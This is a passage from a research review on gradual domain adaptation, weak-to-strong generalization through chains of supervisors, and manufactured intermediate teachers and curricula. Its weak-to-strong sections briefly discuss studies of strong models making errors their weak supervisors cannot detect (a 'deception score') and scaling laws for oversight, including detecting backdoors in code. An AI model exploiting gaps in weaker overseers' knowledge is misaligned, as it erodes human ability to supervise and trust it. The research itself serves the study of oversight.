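On Rotated MNIST, the change comes between one and two given domains. One given domain splits the 45-degree rotation into gaps of 22.5 degrees, and two split it into gaps of 15 degrees. Somewhere between those gap sizes, neighbouring domains become similar enough for GOAT to pair the digits well and for a straight line to follow the rotation closely.

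On Color-Shift MNIST, by contrast, generated domains help most when there are no real intermediate domains, because straight-line interpolation already works across the whole shift. As the number of given domains grows, plain gradual self-training does better, so generated domains add less. The advice to collect a few real domains before generating more therefore applies to shifts like rotation, where the two ends are too far apart to match.

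On rotated digits, once two real domains were available, adding generated domains helped about as much as adding one more real domain. Two real domains with generated ones between them averaged 68.4%, compared with 66.3% for three real domains alone. Three real domains with generated ones averaged 73.9%, compared with 75.5% for four real domains alone. On Portraits, adding generated domains helped less than adding one more real domain. Two real domains with generated ones averaged 78.5%, compared with 80.7% for three real domains alone.

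The real domains don't need known angles or dates. On rotated digits, the order IDOL recovered was nearly as good as the true one, so IDOL could sort a pool of intermediate data into domains, and GOAT could then generate more domains between them.

### GOAT against other ways of using the same data

He et al. also compared GOAT with CoVi, which mixes source and target images at the ratio where the network is least certain. They used the same network and training recipe for both methods, and applied CoVi to each pair of neighbouring domains in turn.

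| Benchmark | Given domains | Gradual self-training | CoVi | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 0 | 50.3% | 48.4% | 48.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 61.6% | 64.2% | 70.3% |
| Rotated MNIST | 4 | 75.5% | 80.7% | 86.4% |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 0 | 40.5% | 40.0% | 79.1% |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 2 | 67.6% | 77.6% | 90.3% |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 4 | 77.4% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Portraits | 0 | 73.3% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
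| Portraits | 2 | 77.0% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| Portraits | 4 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 83.6% |

Mixing gave CoVi no measurable gain without given domains, but with two or four, CoVi improved on plain gradual self-training. On Portraits, it was level with GOAT in every case. The GOAT scores for Rotated MNIST and Portraits are the best of four settings, which slightly overstates its performance. If the four settings are averaged instead, GOAT leads CoVi on Rotated MNIST by about 4 points with either two or four given domains.

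The widest difference is on Color-Shift MNIST without given domains, where GOAT led CoVi by 39 points. Both methods interpolate between the same two data sets, but GOAT moves from source to target in order, while CoVi starts near the point of greatest confusion. A network that labels only 40% of the target correctly may put that point in an unhelpful place. The result is consistent with the idea that an ordered path helps, but the methods also differ in how they pair examples and whether they mix images or features.

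Methods that adapt in one jump provide another reference point. He and colleagues tested three of them: DANN and DeepCoral, which make source and target features look alike, and DeepJDOT, which aligns the domains by optimal transport. They set these against gradual methods with two given domains, so the gradual methods had unlabelled data that the others could not use. Comparing the best of the three with GOAT's four generated domains and no given ones removes that advantage:

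| Method | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-jump method | 51.6% | 65.8% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| GOAT, four generated domains | 47.5% | 79.1% | 74.2% | 66.5% |

GOAT is clearly ahead only on Color-Shift MNIST. On the other three benchmarks, using generated intermediate domains did no better than a good method that uses no intermediate domains.

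### Two moons and a second grid

*Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* compares real and generated intermediate data on a small artificial problem. The data form two interlocking crescents, or "moons", one for each class, and the target is the same shape rotated by 90 degrees. A small network trained on the source had about 50% accuracy on the target, no better than guessing. Gradual self-training on real intermediate rotations raised accuracy by about 40 points, while GIFT, which had only the source and target data, raised it by about 20.

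GIFT therefore recovered about half of the gain, despite a rotation twice as large as the one on which GOAT failed. But the task has only two classes, so there are fewer ways to pair an example wrongly than with ten digits. It is hard in another way, because points in the same place can belong to different classes before and after the rotation. No single classifier can therefore do well on both domains, and GOAT's assumption of a shared labelling rule fails in the original coordinates. The figures are rounded and come from a single demonstration, so they are best read as an illustration.

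A grid like GOAT's appears in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*. The in-between steps of its method, STDW, reweight the training losses without generating samples, which makes them a useful contrast:

| Setting | Rotated MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and target only | 81.5% | 83.7% | 69.7% |
| Four in-between steps | 83.6% | 85.1% | 71.8% |
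| One given domain | 95.9% | 84.1% | 70.1% |
| Four given domains | 96.9% | 85.3% | 73.1% |

On the rotated digits, one real domain added 14.4 points and four extra steps added 2.1, so a more gradual schedule cannot replace real digits at intermediate angles. But on Portraits, the four steps did about as well as four real domains, which seems to contradict GOAT's results.

The contradiction probably arises because the methods differ in how accurate they are without intermediate data. STDW scored 83.7% on Portraits with no intermediate data, more than plain gradual self-training reached with four given domains in He and colleagues' experiments. That left little room for real domains to improve the score. How much a real domain helps therefore depends on how well the method does without one, as well as on the benchmark.

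### What else a real domain adds

A given domain may help by marking the path from source to target, but it also adds data. On Portraits, four given domains of 2,000 new photographs each add 8,000 to the 4,000 in the source and target, whereas GOAT can only recombine the original 4,000. On Cover Type, four given domains add 160,000 rows to the original 100,000.

Extra data alone probably explains only a small part of the difference. In Kumar and colleagues' Portraits experiment, gradual self-training beat direct self-training by 7 points, and adding the photographs without an order gave only 2 of those points. The explanation is weaker for Rotated MNIST because GOAT's version uses the same digits in source and target, so intermediate domains that reuse them would add new angles but no new handwriting.

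The encoder is a more serious complication because GOAT trains it on the given domains. When more domains were given, the encoder was trained on more of the shift. Part of the 16.9-point gain from replacing two generated domains with real ones on Rotated MNIST could therefore come from better features rather than better positions along the path.

With this training, GOAT also passes over the given domains twice, once to train the encoder and once to adapt the classifier. If plain gradual self-training passed over them only once, some of GOAT's advantage could come from the repetition. The repetition is unlikely to be the main cause, because random transport plans brought almost no improvement despite generating as much data.

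### Scores that travel without their conditions

Later papers often quote GOAT's 86.4% on Rotated MNIST without mentioning that it required four given domains. *GDO* (Wang and Huang, 2025) lists it beside 67.7% for GGF and 62.6% for the continuous normalizing flow, and states that the baselines used the same training data sets. The GGF and normalizing flow scores match Zhuang and colleagues' runs without any real intermediate data. The list makes GOAT appear to lead GGF by 18.7 points, but GOAT trailed by 6.2 points when Zhuang and colleagues ran both without given domains.

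*GDO* is also an earlier version of the STDW work, by some of the same researchers. The two papers contain the same grid of results, so they count as one piece of evidence about given domains.

The comparison by Huang and colleagues lists GOAT at 86.4%, 91.8%, 83.6% and 69.9% on the four benchmarks, each the highest score in its grid. The first three scores come from runs with four given domains and the last from a run with three, and the number of generated domains per gap also varies. FlowGDA's scores in that comparison match those from its runs with six given domains.

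When both methods are given four real domains, FlowGDA scores 96.8% on Rotated MNIST, still 10.4 points above GOAT's best, and its lead on Portraits falls from 4.0 points to 2.8. The number of given domains is therefore not the main reason their scores differ.

The results without any given domains are much harder to reconcile. On Rotated MNIST, published scores for this setting include:

| Method | Accuracy without given domains |
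|---|---|
| Self-training on the target, He and colleagues | 50.3% |
| GOAT, best setting | 48.5% |
| STDW without in-between steps | 81.5% |
| FlowGDA | 92.6% |

The four runs are not directly comparable because their networks and training differ, and GOAT freezes its encoder while FlowGDA keeps training its own. FlowGDA's direct jump scores higher than GOAT's best result with four given domains, which would remove most of the case for intermediate data on this benchmark if the runs posed the same problem. Huang and colleagues used a 60-degree target when they tested where to place an intermediate domain, while GOAT used 45 degrees. The larger angle should make the task harder, so it would not explain a higher score.

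The pairing of examples could matter more. FlowGDA pairs examples by their position in two batches. If both domains held the same digits in the same order and were not shuffled, every digit would be paired with its own rotated copy. FlowGDA would then use the correct matching, which GOAT has to estimate. This is only a possibility, and shuffling the two domains independently would rule it out.

Scores can also vary within a single paper. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* reports 83.6% ± 1.2 on Rotated MNIST in one table and 88.1% ± 1.5 in another, both for STDW with four in-between steps and no given intermediate domains. This 4.5-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between competing methods.

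### A fair test

A fair comparison would use one network, one training schedule and the same number of steps throughout. No digit or person would appear in more than one domain, so that no method could benefit from exact copies. Every run would also start from the same encoder, trained only on the source and target. The experiment would then compare four kinds of intermediate domain, each with the same number of examples:

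| Intermediate domains | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point |
| Real examples, divided at random | The value of extra data without a path |
| Real examples, in order | The value of extra data with the real path |
| Generated from source and target | The value of an estimated path without extra data |

The gap between ordered and random real examples would measure how much the path contributes. The gap between generated and ordered real domains would measure how much is lost by generating, and the random domains would indicate how much of that loss is due to missing data. Researchers would have to choose the number of domains and every other setting without target labels, since those labels are unavailable when these methods are needed.

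Each existing experiment covers part of this design. Chen and Chao compared random and ordered real domains, but not generated ones. He et al. compared generated and ordered real domains, but let the encoder learn from the real ones. Their test of transport plans held the amount of data equal, but all its intermediate domains were generated.

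## Does a chain of intermediate models help a weak supervisor?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model, trained on a weaker model's labels, performs better than the weaker model. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and a weak model can stand in for those people. When the gap in ability is wide, researchers could instead use bootstrapping, in which the weak model's labels train a slightly larger model, that model's labels train the next, and so on up to the strong model.

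Experiments from 2026 gave mixed results. Chains of intermediate models did slightly worse than direct teaching on mathematics problems but slightly better on chess puzzles, where the gain was larger when a filter removed doubtful labels at every step.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual set-up and its measure. They train a weak model on true labels and let it label new examples. One copy of the strong model, the student, trains on those labels. Another copy trains on true labels, and its score serves as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

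PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6. The PGR is 0 when the student only matches its teacher and 1 when it does as well as it would with true labels. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a version that sets negative values to 0.

The measure doesn't account for how good the strong model was before training. If it scored 75% in this example, training on the weak labels lowered its score by 3 points, yet the PGR is still 0.6. For this reason, *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) compares the student with the original strong model. In its mathematics tests, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on weak labels often made it worse.

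### Growing models instead of changing data

Like gradual self-training, a chain of supervisors passes pseudo-labels through a series of short steps and can pass errors along with them. It uses larger models at each step on a fixed task, whereas gradual self-training applies one type of model to changing data.

Short steps between models help for a different reason than short steps between domains. When the data shifts only a little, most of the pseudo-labels stay correct. But the weak model's labels contain the same mistakes whether the student is twice or a hundred times the size of its teacher, so the size of the step can affect only how the student responds to those mistakes.

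A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would gain nothing, and a chain of such students would only repeat the original teacher's predictions. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analysed this problem for linear regression, with a teacher and student of equal capacity. They found that the student beats its teacher only when it has enough pseudo-labels to learn from, but not so many that it reproduces the teacher's errors.

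Large language models also have knowledge from pretraining on large amounts of text, which can help them avoid copying a supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. This is a reason not to use a chain, since an intermediate model may copy mistakes that the strong model would have avoided, then pass them on as labels.

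### Chains on mathematics problems

In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested chains of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used true answers to train only the smallest model, through reinforcement learning, and it scored 39.8% on the test problems. The best version of each student then served as the teacher for the next.

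The students did not copy their teachers' solutions. Each student wrote its own solution, and the teacher scored every token (a word or part of a word) by

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

A token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.4 and the student 0.2 earns log 2, or about 0.69, so the student learns to use it more often. The highest accuracies during training were:

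| Student | Taught directly by the smallest model | Taught through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0% to 71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. A variant that rewards the change reinforcement learning had made in the teacher showed the same pattern: at 14 billion parameters, direct teaching reached 79.9% and the full chain 79.4%. Bao and colleagues ran each pairing only once, and some chains share links, so differences of about a point are weak evidence that chains do harm, but better evidence that they brought no worthwhile gain.

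The intermediate teachers did score higher than the original one. The model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 53.0%, but its 3-billion student still did worse than the one taught directly by the smallest model. Bao and colleagues fitted a formula that describes this:

student's error ≈ 0.97 × S^(−0.30) × T^(0.27) × E^(0.95),

where S and T are the sizes of student and teacher in billions of parameters, and E is the teacher's error. It applies when the teacher is no larger than the student. For the 3-billion student, it gives an error of about 36% with the smallest model as teacher and 38% with the intermediate one. The intermediate teacher's lower error helps, but its larger size counts against it by slightly more.

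The formula was fitted partly to the chains themselves, so a separate test is better evidence. Bao and colleagues stopped training a 3-billion-parameter teacher early, at 66.0% accuracy, and compared it with a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher at 63.6%. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 73.8% with the more accurate teacher and 77.5% with the less accurate one. Links spaced evenly by accuracy would therefore not be evenly spaced by how well they teach. A possible explanation, which they have not tested, is that each link passes on only some of what the original expert learned.

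### Chains on chess, with and without a filter

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built chains of Qwen3 models for chess puzzles, starting from one with 0.6 billion parameters. In some runs they filtered the labels. Their filter is a small network that reads the teacher's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is right, and the student trains only on the answers rated highest. With the smallest model as teacher, about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. The percentages of puzzles solved were:

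| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, unfiltered | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Direct, filtered | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| True labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

The unfiltered chain recovered the most points where direct teaching fell furthest short of training on true labels. At 4 billion parameters, the shortfall was 9.2 points and the chain recovered 3.1 of them. At 14 billion, the shortfall was 1.9 points and the chain recovered 1.0.

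With the filter, the 14-billion-parameter students beat the one trained on true labels, so that student's score was not an upper limit. Most of this advantage came from which puzzles the filter kept. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that had passed the filter but replaced the teacher's moves with the true answers, the directly taught 14-billion-parameter student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves.

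The filtered chain beat filtered direct teaching by 4.1 points, the best recent result for bootstrapping, but this gain does not come from weak supervision alone. The filter must be trained on puzzles with known answers. Because it uses the activations of one teacher, each new teacher needs its own filter, so every link in the chain requires true labels.

### The original bootstrapping experiment

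In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping on chess puzzles, using models from the GPT-4 family. With direct teaching, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to 0 for the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. They therefore placed two intermediate sizes between the weak model and the strong one, making three rounds of teaching. As the students grew, accuracy levelled off with direct teaching but kept rising with the chains. The improvement was greatest for the largest students. Burns and colleagues plot the chains' scores but do not list them.

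An invented example shows why three short steps can beat one long one. Suppose the weak model scores 20%, and the next three sizes would score 35%, 50% and 65% with true labels. If every short step has a PGR of 0.4, the chain runs as follows:

| Student's ceiling | Teacher's score | Gap | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20% | 15 | 26% |
| 50% | 26% | 24 | 35.6% |
| 65% | 35.6% | 29.4 | 47.4% |

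The gap widens at each step because every teacher falls short of its own ceiling. Even so, the chain recovers 27.4 of the 45 points between 20% and 65%, an overall PGR of 0.61. Direct teaching would reach only 22% with a PGR of 0.05, but it would beat the chain with a PGR of 0.7, reaching 51.5%.

A chain is therefore useful mainly when direct teaching gets much worse as the gap grows. Burns and colleagues found this on chess but not on their other tasks. On 22 language benchmarks, the PGR of direct teaching rose with student size and was often above 0.5 for the largest students, and bootstrapping brought only small gains in early experiments. On reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer), direct teaching usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Bootstrapping did not help there, since small gaps were hardly easier to cross than large ones. They concluded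 that a simple chain can help in some settings but would not be enough by itself to align a model far more capable than its supervisor.

The same reasoning fits the mathematics results. Calculated from the scores of Bao and colleagues, the PGR of direct teaching is 0.64 for the 3-billion student and about 0.80 for the 14-billion one, so the wider gap caused no loss that a chain could recover. Copying the teacher's solutions did cause losses, and they grew with the size of the student. When students began by training on solutions written by the smallest model, their best accuracy fell by 6.6 points at 3 billion parameters, 15.7 at 7 billion and 19.4 at 14 billion. A chain might help with that kind of training, but Bao and colleagues did not test one.

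Chains also have to compete with better one-step methods. On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for confident predictions even where it disagreed with the weak labels. This raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap between supervisor and student. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that, in later one-step work with Qwen models, human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 by tuning earlier methods, while AI agents found methods that reached 0.97. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production.

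### Errors the weak model cannot see

Average accuracy can hide where a student goes wrong. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied mistakes in areas that the strong model understands and its weak supervisor does not. The weak model taught the strong one to prefer harmless answers, while other training data rewarded helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. Yang and colleagues collected the examples that the strong model got right without the conflict but wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these examples on which the strong model was knowledgeable and the weak model was not. If the conflict causes 200 such errors and 60 are on examples where only the strong model was knowledgeable, the score is 0.3.

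Deception scores rose as the gap between the weak and strong models widened. Yang and colleagues then put an intermediate model between various weak supervisors and the strong model, Mistral-7B. This raised accuracy and consistently lowered the deception score, though they call the effect limited. The intermediate model probably helps because it has some knowledge the weak model lacks, so it can correct the strong model in those areas. Keeping only the weak model's correct and confident labels did not lower the deception score, although similar filtering had raised accuracy on chess.

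"Deception" is too strong a word for what the score measures, because the score records where mistakes fall and gives no direct evidence of intent. Some rise in the score would also occur by chance, since a stronger model knows more things that its supervisor doesn't. Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the share of such knowledge, so chance does not fully explain the rise.

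A chain can also pass on a weak model's factual errors along with the intended skill. Somerstep and colleagues had weak models teach GPT-4o mini to answer questions like a pirate, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the intermediate model. One of the weak models, Falcon-7B, got the style right but named John Wayne as the star of a film that starred Paul Newman.

They compared the chain with two other methods. In refinement, the strong model sees a few weak answers as examples of the style, writes its own answers to the remaining questions and trains on those. In data doubling, it trains on both the weak answer and its own original answer to each question. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10 for content and style. Averaged over four weak teachers, the grades on two sets of questions were:

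| Method | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Data doubling | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Training through the chain taught the style well but produced much less accurate answers than refinement. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that the intermediate model somewhat reduced the loss of accuracy but still passed on too many of the weak model's errors. Refinement avoids most of these errors because the facts come from the strong model.

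### Chains that check, and the models available

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) analyses a chain used for oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. It uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to find the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. For a gap of 400 points, the chance was 51.7% when oversight took the form of a debate, but 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The chances were even lower for stronger systems.

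All the training experiments used chains of existing models. Qwen2.5 models, for example, come in a few fixed sizes, so Bao and colleagues could include or skip the 3-billion-parameter model between the 1.5- and 7-billion ones, but they had no model to add between 7 and 14 billion. "Can intermediate supervisors be manufactured?" covers models and tasks built to fill such gaps.

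## Can intermediate supervisors be manufactured?

Suppose a person who can mark school algebra but not research mathematics has to supervise a model that is better at both. There is a gap in ability between the person and the model, and a gap in difficulty between the problems the person can check and the problems that matter. Chains of existing models address only the gap in ability, and only at the model sizes available.

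Researchers have built models intermediate between two others and generated series of increasingly difficult tasks. Most of the intermediate models come from knowledge distillation, which trains a small student to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Distillation therefore starts with a good teacher, unlike weak-to-strong generalization, which starts with a poor one.

### Teacher assistants

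*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar et al., 2019) found that a better teacher can produce a worse student. The student was an image classifier with 2 convolutional layers, and the teachers had between 4 and 10. As the teacher grew, its accuracy kept rising, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that a small network cannot copy a very complex one, and that a large teacher puts so much probability on its top answer that its output gives the student little information about the other classes.

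Their remedy was a teacher assistant, a network of medium size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. Student accuracies were:

| Student and data | No teacher | Taught directly | Taught through an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.5% |
| Plain network, CIFAR-100 | 41.1% | 44.6% | 44.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 61.8% |
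| ResNet, ImageNet | 65.2% | 66.6% | 67.4% |

Using the assistant raised test accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points over direct teaching. Each score is the best test accuracy from 120 runs with different settings, so gains this small are weak evidence on their own, although accuracy rose in all five comparisons.

The choice of assistant also mattered. For a 10-layer teacher and a 2-layer student, the best assistant had 4 layers rather than 6, because accuracy does not rise evenly with size and the 4-layer network was closer to halfway in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an 8-layer assistant gave 44.3% accuracy, slightly less than direct teaching, although Mirzadeh and colleagues state that an assistant of any size beats direct teaching.

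They also tried every possible chain of assistants. For the smallest student, the chain that used every available size did best. The students in these experiments trained on the true labels as well as on their teachers' outputs, so the labels could correct mistakes that an assistant introduced.

### Earlier checkpoints of a teacher

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, provide a ready-made series of increasingly capable teachers. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies why learning from them can help.

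The main test was a puzzle called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, all either +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the product of six of them is positive. The student has to learn which six. This is hard because knowing even five of the six numbers doesn't help predict the label. A network's accuracy therefore stays near chance for a long time and then jumps.

The teacher, with 50,000 hidden units, made this jump after about 10 million training steps. Panigrahi and colleagues then trained students with only 100 units, first on one early checkpoint for a million steps and then on the finished teacher. They compared checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of the jump, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Only the middle checkpoint brought the student to 100% accuracy.

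In the middle of the jump, the teacher's predictions depend partly on the individual values of the six relevant numbers. These predictions are often wrong, but they show which positions matter. The finished teacher's predictions are correct but have almost no such dependence, so the student has to search for the positions itself.

If k of d numbers matter, finding them from true labels takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples, or 10 billion when k is 6 and d is 100. With the right checkpoint, the student's relevant weights stand out after about k² examples times a logarithmic factor. Here k² is 36, although the formula leaves out constant factors. The proof assumes large training batches, but the experiments trained on one example at a time.

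Checkpoints also helped with real text. A small model trained on Wikipedia and books predicted hidden words more accurately when it learned from a series of the teacher's checkpoints than from the finished teacher alone.

Panigrahi and colleagues call this a plausible mechanism for weak-to-strong generalization, because the most useful checkpoint was less accurate than the finished teacher. But that checkpoint's errors helped only because they pointed to the right positions, and a weak supervisor's errors may not do that. The student also finished training with an accurate teacher. The researchers used the teacher's accuracy to locate the jump, and measuring that accuracy requires true labels.

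Training a network less does not usually make it a better teacher. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained one network for 5, 10, 15 or 100 passes over the data, the more accurate versions were better teachers.

### A teacher that moves

Shing, Misaki and colleagues (2025), in *TAID*, generated the intermediate teacher instead of training one. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. TAID trains the student to match

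pₜ = softmax((1 − t) × student's logits + t × teacher's logits),

while t rises to 1. This is the interpolation formula of GIFT and GOAT, applied to predictions instead of features.

For a choice between two words, only the difference between their logits matters. Suppose the student's difference is −1, which gives the first word a probability of 27%, and the teacher's is 3, which gives it 95%. At t = 0.25, the target difference is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, which gives a probability of 50%. At t = 0.5, the probability would be 73%. The formula uses the student's latest logits, so the target also moves as the student improves. An adaptive schedule raises t faster when the student is learning quickly.

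Shing and colleagues trained small chat models in this way, and GPT-4 graded their conversations on a benchmark called MT-Bench:

| Target | Phi-3-mini to TinyLlama | Llama 2 to TinyLlama | StableLM Zephyr to Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher | 2.71 | 3.99 | 2.74 |
| TAID, t rising steadily | 3.44 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| TAID, adaptive schedule | 4.05 | 4.27 | 3.05 |

The moving target helped in all three cases, and the adaptive schedule accounted for about half of the total gain. When t rose steadily instead, the moving target did slightly worse than some methods that used a fixed teacher with a different loss, one of which scored 3.48 on the first pair of models. In a test of further pretraining, TAID averaged 40.1 over six benchmarks, compared with 39.9 for the fixed teacher, so the benefit can be very small.

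TAID's clearest success was with teachers much larger than the student. Shing and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter student with teachers of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With TAID, the student kept improving as the teacher grew, but its results were inconsistent with a fixed target.

### Reversing the direction

These constructions all take their answers from the stronger model. An assistant learns from the teacher, a checkpoint comes from the teacher's training, and TAID's target finishes at the teacher's predictions. With a weak supervisor, TAID's formula would start at the strong student's predictions and finish at the weak model's, so the last stage would train the student to copy the weak model's errors. Stopping at t = 0.5 would keep some weight on the student's own predictions, much like the confidence reward that Burns and colleagues used. This would limit imitation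 of the weak model but would not provide a more capable supervisor.

An assistant makes the target easier to copy, which helps a small student that cannot copy its teacher directly. But a strong student can copy a weak teacher too well, and an assistant does not address that problem. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large study of language models in which additional labels from the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the capacity gap was wide.

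Blending the weights of two models might also produce intermediate ones. Direct averaging requires networks of the same shape, so it cannot combine a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one. It could combine a strong model's weights from before and after good training on the task, as the scaled adapters did for image generators, but the well-trained version isn't available when the only supervisor is weak.

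Pruning, which removes parts of a network, avoids that difficulty because the strong model's pretrained weights already exist. *Inplace knowledge distillation with teacher assistant for improved training* (2021) uses a teacher assistant to train flexible networks, which can run at several sizes. A pruned copy of a 14-billion-parameter model could fill the gap that Bao and colleagues had above 7 billion. It would still have to learn the task from the weak model's labels, so pruning can't supply the missing accuracy.

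### Longer sums, labelled by the model itself

The other approach keeps the model and changes the tasks. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small transformer on 2 million correctly answered additions of up to 16 digits, written with the units first. They then repeated three steps:

1. Generate 50,000 additions that are one digit longer.
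2. Let the current model answer them.
3. Train the model on these answers together with all the earlier data.

The model eventually became almost perfect at 100 digits without being given any correct answers beyond 16 digits. This is gradual self-training with the number of digits as the index, except that the model also keeps training on the old data. The same method extended string copying from 10 characters to more than 120.

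Harder tasks required filtering the answers. For ordinary addition, with the units digit last, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds when the model trained on every answer. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. Accuracy then stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

For multiplication, they trained five models with different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of a 5-digit and a 6-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With the vote and the length filter together, models that had started with 5-digit numbers became almost perfect at multiplying 9-digit ones.

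Without enough filtering, the errors cause what Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche, in which mistakes at one length lower accuracy at the next, producing more mistakes. When they inserted errors on purpose, systematic ones such as dropped digits did more damage than random numbers. Models tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5, but their accuracy on examples they had once mislabelled fell further as training continued.

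The experimenters knew exactly how hard each problem was and could generate as many as they liked. Even so, the steps had to stay small, and multiplication worked only when the training examples included the intermediate results. Larger steps reached 10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41, but the experimenters chose those steps using accuracy on the test set, which requires answers that would normally be missing.

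### Problems a model writes for another copy of itself

Digit count doesn't determine the difficulty of ordinary mathematics problems. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a method in which a model invents its own easier problems. The experiments started from competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to a correct answer, so it makes little progress on problems the model almost never solves.

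SOAR uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes sets of 64 questions with answers, without seeing the hard problems. The student trains briefly on each set, then attempts a sample of the hard problems, whose true answers are known. The teacher's reward is the student's improvement on these problems. The student normally returns to its starting state after training. When the average reward is high enough, though, the improved student becomes the new starting point, and SOAR keeps the questions that helped it.

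Sundaram and colleagues then trained new students on the generated questions they had kept and the hard problems, and gave them 32 attempts at each unseen hard problem. On the MATH collection, students trained on hard problems alone solved 9.6% of the unseen problems at least once. Adding the generated questions raised this by about 9 points, while using four times as much computation on the hard problems raised it by only 2.8 points. On HARP, another collection, the generated questions added 4.2 points.

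The generated questions recovered 75% of the gain from 6,750 easier real problems on MATH and 50% on HARP. By comparison, four generated domains recovered anywhere from none to all of the gain from real domains, depending on the benchmark.

By another model's assessment, only 32.8% of SOAR's generated questions came with a fully correct solution. But SOAR's students also trained on real problems with true answers, which could override what they had learned from wrong ones. The errors in addition problems were far more harmful, probably because nothing corrected them.

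The true answers were also essential for choosing the questions. For comparison, three teachers were rewarded for moderately difficult questions, whether or not those questions helped with the hard problems. More of their solutions were correct (55%), but their questions were much less varied and students learned less from them. One teacher's students made little or no progress on any of the test collections.

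### Ladders grown from hard problems

In this kind of training, a model learns from a problem only if it solves the problem on some attempts and fails on others. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0, and its training signal is that reward minus the average over all attempts. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, the signal is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. With 0 or 8 successes, it is zero for every attempt. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that most existing methods cannot learn from questions that a model always fails or always solves.

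Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, found that about 88% of a collection of 78,000 mathematics problems gave no signal to the model gpt-oss-120b. They used the hardest ones to grow new problems:

1. A strong model solves a hard problem and splits it into up to three easier ones, which it can split again.
2. The method keeps a split only if seeing the solved parts helps some weaker model with the whole.
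3. The strong model writes harder variants of the smallest parts and combines them into new problems with a structure like the original's.
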